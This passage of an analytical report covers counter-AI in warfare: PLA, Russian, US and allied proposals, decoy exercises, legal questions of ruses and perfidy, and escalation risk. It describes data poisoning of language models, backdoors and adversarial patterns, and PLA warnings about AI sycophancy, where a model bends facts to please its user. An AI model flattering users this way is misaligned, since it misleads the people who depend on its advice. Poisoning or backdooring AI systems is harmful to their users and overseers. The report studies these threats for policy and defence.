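Defense One also describes a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks as non-destructive ways to defeat AI. Apart from "reversal", which may mean reverse-engineering a model, these correspond closely to the classes in NIST's taxonomy. The list suggests that Chinese military researchers follow the same literature as researchers elsewhere, but it is not evidence that they have made any of these attacks work against a foreign system.

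Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, said that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". In Defense Priorities' *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), he attributes this to the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" proposal, which would use large numbers of drones to defend Taiwan. If he is right, the PLA is preparing for cheap drones that recognise their own targets, which would be hard to jam and too numerous to shoot down one by one.

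### Decoys at Zhurihe

One example of Chinese practice is an exercise at Zhurihe, a desert training ground, in which Red, the PLA's home side, used decoys to fool the sensors and AI-assisted targeting of Blue, the simulated enemy. Red's commander had set out decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units. Blue opened a night strike that appeared to destroy Red's artillery, then began to move to avoid return fire. But Blue had given away its positions by shooting at the decoys, and exercise control stopped the action and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

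Defense One's account doesn't show how much the AI contributed to Blue's defeat. Human gunners might well have fired at the same decoys. To find out, the PLA would have to repeat the attack with people choosing the targets, and again without the decoys. The software was Chinese, so the result is weak evidence about American targeting systems. Nothing in the account suggests that Red computed a pattern against Blue's model.

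In August 2023 an air force drone regiment also added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese companies sell camouflage that covers several sensor types, false-signal generators, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. They also sell software such as RealAI's RealSafe, which generates inputs meant to fool a customer's own models. Defense One argues that people also learn how to attack from defensive tools like this. The same is true of the tools DARPA released to the public under GARD.

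| Kind of evidence | Public Chinese example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Official strategy | Military strategies of 2015 and 2019 | The leadership expects AI to change warfare |
| Military commentary | *PLA Daily*, May 2025 | Writers favour attacking data, algorithms and computing power together |
| Research | PLA study, 2024 | Researchers know the main kinds of attack |
| Training | Zhurihe exercise | Decoys worked against a Chinese force using AI |
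| Proven capability against foreign AI | No publicly documented case | Nothing either way |

Chinese newspapers sometimes make stronger claims. A *People's Daily* article of 1 January 2026 said that AI-driven electronic warfare was moving from experiment to active deployment, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media in English. The article recommended AI-generated decoys and spare communication links, among other countermeasures. The claim belongs in the table's second row because it comes without a named system or a measured effect.

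### Training commanders to doubt their own AI

The same Chinese writers also worry about their own side's use of AI. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Later commentary suggested recording when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and having them explain why.

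The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on an earlier article, which insisted that AI remain "a tool guided by human judgment". Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that *PLA Daily* has also warned about AI sycophancy, in which a model bends the facts to suit its user. An enemy could exploit this. If a commander already expects a landing in the north, a few false signs of one may be enough, because the assistant will tend to agree. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, the PLA is probably also concerned that foreign agencies could use generative AI to plant convincing fakes.

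The PLA's reasons for buying AI make this kind of training harder. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by the Washington research centre CSET of PLA requests to suppliers, found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. An officer who needs the software because his judgement is weak is poorly placed to overrule it. Too much doubt is also harmful, because rejecting good advice helps the enemy. Instructors would therefore need to count both how often officers accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

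CSET also found numerous requests for technology to detect American naval forces. These give US planners some indication of which Chinese models they would most want to deceive.

### Russian practice without a published theory

Puranen and Kukkola read Russian military and foreign-policy journals from January 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven core assumptions about AI, none of which is a doctrine for attacking an opponent's AI. The closest is the belief that AI offers an asymmetric response to the West, a cheap and indirect way to exploit the weaknesses of a richer enemy. Russian writers also stress information superiority, which includes manipulating what the opponent knows. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022.

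The two researchers were asking how AI would change warfare, so they may have missed specialist work on camouflage or radar. Russian forces have, after all, put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks. Russia's practice is visible but it has published little theory, and the reverse is true of China. No one has published a reliable measurement of the effect on an enemy's model in either case.

### American and allied proposals

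Soldiers learn to fire at an enemy to keep his head down while their comrades move. Brian Strom, a US Marine Corps major, pointed out in *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), a thesis for the Marine Corps' staff college, that an autonomous weapon feels no fear and will not take cover, so fire affects it only by damaging it. This is a good tactical reason for deceiving such weapons, and Strom wanted the Pentagon to invest in doing so. He compared evasion with poisoning on simulated data, but his experiments used simple models and are a long way from a field-ready method.

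In an opinion article for C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, a former Pentagon information-warfare researcher, called for a full American doctrine of "AI counter measures". He recommended polluting the text that Chinese language models learn from, studying the PLA's culture for likely design flaws, exploiting its leaders' biases, and burning out computer chips with microwaves.

De Caro's model for pollution is chaff, the foil strips that blinded German radar in the Second World War. He suggests giving secret weapons names that already produce thousands of unrelated search results. The analogy is weak because chaff reflected radio waves however skilled the radar operator was, while a good analyst or language model can use the surrounding words to tell whether a name refers to an aircraft or a celebrity. Text published online would also reach American, allied and civilian models. Microwave weapons, whose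 range he puts at about three miles, don't share this problem. But they destroy electronics whether or not a device runs AI, so they require no special knowledge of machine learning.

Officials sometimes use "offensive" more narrowly, to describe a red team's attacks on its own side's systems. In The Cipher Brief, a former head of digital transformation at the CIA calls for offensive counter-AI capabilities and gives such a red team as the example. DARPA's SABER programme develops attack tools for a similar purpose.

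Allied writers have made similar proposals:

- Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper for the Australian Defence College, builds operational concepts around AI's ability to find hidden things and its tendency to be fooled.
- The Forge, the Australian defence website, has carried an argument for "hybrid counter-AI" that opens with an imagined battle over the Senkaku Islands in 2035.
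- Chang Chih-wei (張志威), in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article on PLA wargaming in Taiwan's naval journal, fears that Chinese AI will predict where Taiwan hides its forces. He recommends data pollution and tactical deception to spoil its predictions.

Chang's proposal has a clear military purpose, since a weaker navy survives partly by being hard to find. It also shows that counter-AI need not involve a computed attack. If the Chinese system predicts hiding places from past exercises, Taiwan could mislead it by using different places in exercises than it would use in a war, but its crews would then get less practice in the wartime locations.

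### The Atlantic Council's study for NATO

Kunertova studied how an enemy might attack NATO's AI, but either side could use the methods she lists. She drew on published sources, interviews and a closed workshop in Washington. The experts thought the four most likely actions were blinding sensors, feeding algorithms information that fits no pattern, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Only the second targets how a model interprets data, and it doesn't necessarily involve adversarial machine learning. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI-enabled system, followed by data and algorithms, and then computing power.

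That ranking is expert opinion rather than a test result, but it gives a planner good reason to compare any computed attack with a well-written fraudulent e-mail to the system's operator.

Kunertova also advises NATO to keep the workings of its sensitive AI secret, so that an enemy cannot judge what an attack would achieve. Secrecy could leave an attacker unsure of success even if it weakened the attack as little as it did in RAND's experiment. NATO itself would need to understand the system well enough to tell an attack from a fault, as she recommends.

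### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot tell whether any force has stolen an opponent's model, planted a backdoor in it, or tested an adversarial pattern against it. Even a successful attack may go unrecognised, because observers who see a missile miss a truck may blame the weather, the pilot or the missile itself.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. The PLA debates counter-AI in its newspaper, while comparable American work may be classified, so a count of articles could make China look further ahead than it is. The articles may also serve other purposes, such as persuading Chinese officers to accept new training or making foreign commanders distrust their own equipment. The safest conclusion is that several countries have considered attacking military AI and that their capabilities are unknown.

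### Lawful ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. A pattern that makes a model fail to detect a tank most naturally counts as camouflage.

The treaty bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting him to believe that the law protects someone or requires him to hold his fire. Pretending to surrender and then shooting is the standard example. China and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but its law-of-war manual also bans killing or wounding by perfidy.

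The Cipher Brief's article describes a hypothetical pattern that makes a military drone classify enemy vehicles as civilian infrastructure. If the vehicles drive away, the deception has not killed, injured or captured anyone, so the ban on perfidy would probably not apply. The case is much more serious if the crews use their false identity to get close and open fire.

The treaty refers to an adversary's confidence, so lawyers must decide whether a machine can be a victim of perfidy. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses malware that poses as a legitimate medical signal to disrupt an enemy commander's pacemaker. Most of the experts thought betraying the device's confidence was enough, while others thought a person had to be deceived. On the majority's view, a pattern that makes an AI system classify a tank as an ambulance could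 be perfidious even if no person saw the classification.

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty when they design the attack. If they compute a pattern that pushes a model towards a specific label, they can avoid protected categories such as ambulances. If the pattern only pushes the model away from "tank", they should check which label the model gives instead, because it may be a protected one.

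There is a humanitarian reason to be careful even where the law is unclear. Once a force learns that its AI can mistake enemy tanks for ambulances, it may stop trusting the ambulance label, which would endanger real ambulances.

### Whether deception can be an attack

The word "attack" has a technical meaning in law, and different rules apply in peace and in war. In peacetime, the main question is whether an operation amounts to a use of force against another state. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations would probably fall below that threshold, even if they were disruptive. It notes that many people regard Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as a use of force, though no state had said so. An operation below the threshold can still break other rules, such as the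 ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Anyone who carries one out must aim only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Painting a truck is not an act of violence, but if the paint causes a missile to hit a bus instead, someone has carried out an attack. The legal question is then which side owed those duties to the passengers.

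Legal scholar Jonathan Kwik addresses this problem in *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He proposes that an attacker's responsibilities should pass to the author of a countermeasure when the harm is foreseeable. The table applies this idea to four simplified cases.

| Countermeasure | Foreseeable result | Who probably has the attacker's duties |
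|---|---|---|
| Pattern that hides a truck | The weapon finds no target | The weapon's user |
| Decoy in an empty field | The weapon hits the decoy | The weapon's user |
| Pattern that makes a weapon choose the next vehicle, on a road full of civilians | The weapon may hit a civilian car | Disputed |
| False signal that steers a missile into a village | The missile hits civilians | The deceiver |

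The third case is the hardest for adversarial machine learning. The designer of a patch usually knows that it lowers the score for "truck" but may not know what the weapon will do next. If responsibility depended only on what the designer foresaw, a force would have an incentive not to test its patches near civilian vehicles. A standard based on what a reasonable person should have foreseen would remove much of that incentive.

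There is also an objection to transferring responsibility too readily. Camouflage has always increased the chance that an enemy will hit something else, and the law still allows it. If hiding a vehicle made its crew responsible for the enemy's mistakes, the enemy would have less reason to build a reliable weapon.

### Who answers for a deceived weapon

Being deceived does not free the user of a weapon from responsibility. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If a new pattern makes a detector mark buses as launchers, a commander who has never heard of it may have made a reasonable mistake. That defence is much weaker for a commander who has received several reports of the pattern's effect and still lets the weapon fire on its own.

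The deceiving side must also protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Placing a convincing decoy launcher in a school playground would be very hard to reconcile with that duty, even though decoys are lawful in themselves. Both sides can therefore be at fault for the same strike, and each state is responsible for violations by its own armed forces.

Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly believed that a bus was a launcher will usually have committed no crime, and the engineer who trained the model probably hasn't either. A state may then owe compensation to the families of the dead even though no court can convict anyone.

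Investigators would also need evidence that deception occurred. A missile destroys its own computer when it explodes, so they might have only the data it sent beforehand. Kunertova warns that complex AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. A state could use this to blame a careless strike on enemy deception. Logs that independent experts can examine would make that excuse easier to check.

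The law also limits de Caro's most extreme suggestion. He cites the bombing of German rocket scientists and the assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists, and writes that advances in AI that threaten a country's existence "may be dealt with in similar fashion". Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross's guidance generally does not count scientists who design weapons as taking a direct part, so a civilian would not normally become a lawful target by writing software for an enemy.

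### Whether a deceived opponent would act rashly

The main strategic objection to counter-AI concerns warning and command systems. If leaders rely on AI to warn them of an attack and then discover that an enemy has tampered with the system, they cannot know what else the enemy has altered. They may suspect that the enemy blinded them in order to strike. If they expect to lose their own weapons in that strike, they have a reason to use them first.

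But doubt can also make people hesitate. A leader who distrusts an alarm may wait for a second source, which everyone would want if the alarm were false. The PLA's training to question AI would encourage such caution.

Both arguments can be right, because tampering makes an alarm less convincing and silence less reassuring. In an invented example, a leader initially puts the chance that an attack is under way at 1%. A trusted system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. Once the leader suspects tampering, they assume rates of 80% and 20% instead. In the last row, the leader also treats the tampering as a sign of preparation for an attack and raises the initial estimate to 20%.

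| What the leader believes | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack when the system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| The system is sound | 50% | 0.01% |
| Someone has tampered with it, but this is routine spying | 4% | 0.25% |
| Someone has tampered with it to prepare an attack | 50% | 6% |

In the second row, deception makes the leader hesitate, because an alarm that once meant an even chance of attack now means a 4% chance. In the third, an alarm is as frightening as before, and there is a 6% chance of attack even when no alarm sounds, so a leader who would act on a 5% risk would act without one. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the leader interprets the tampering, which the side that did it cannot control.

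Kunertova concludes from a workshop that targets, physical damage and casualties drive escalation, and that the use of AI in general does not. Participants considered how to respond to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They rejected using a nuclear explosion over NATO territory to disable the drones' electronics.

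However, the participants were responding to an attack by AI, not to an attack on their own warning systems. They were also experts in a Washington meeting room, under no real threat. Kunertova herself accepts that losing a clear picture of events in a crisis makes misjudgement more likely, and that attacks on essential AI may justify stronger responses than ordinary cyber exchanges do.

Russian leaders might also react differently. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russian writers fear AI could enable a first strike that destroys a country's leadership or nuclear forces. Someone with that fear would see interference with a warning system as much closer to the third row of the table than the second. Some Chinese writers are less worried. Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University expects robotic forces to make limited wars between great powers easier to control, though he also thinks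 they will make states more willing to use force.

The risks of attacking an opponent's AI vary with the target, which is a reason to choose targets carefully. An adversarial pattern on a truck affects one engagement, and the crew can cover it. A backdoor in a national command system could remain there for years, and its discovery during a crisis could be more dangerous than its use. A satellite or radar may support both conventional operations and nuclear warning, so an attacker who wants only to hide a convoy could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.
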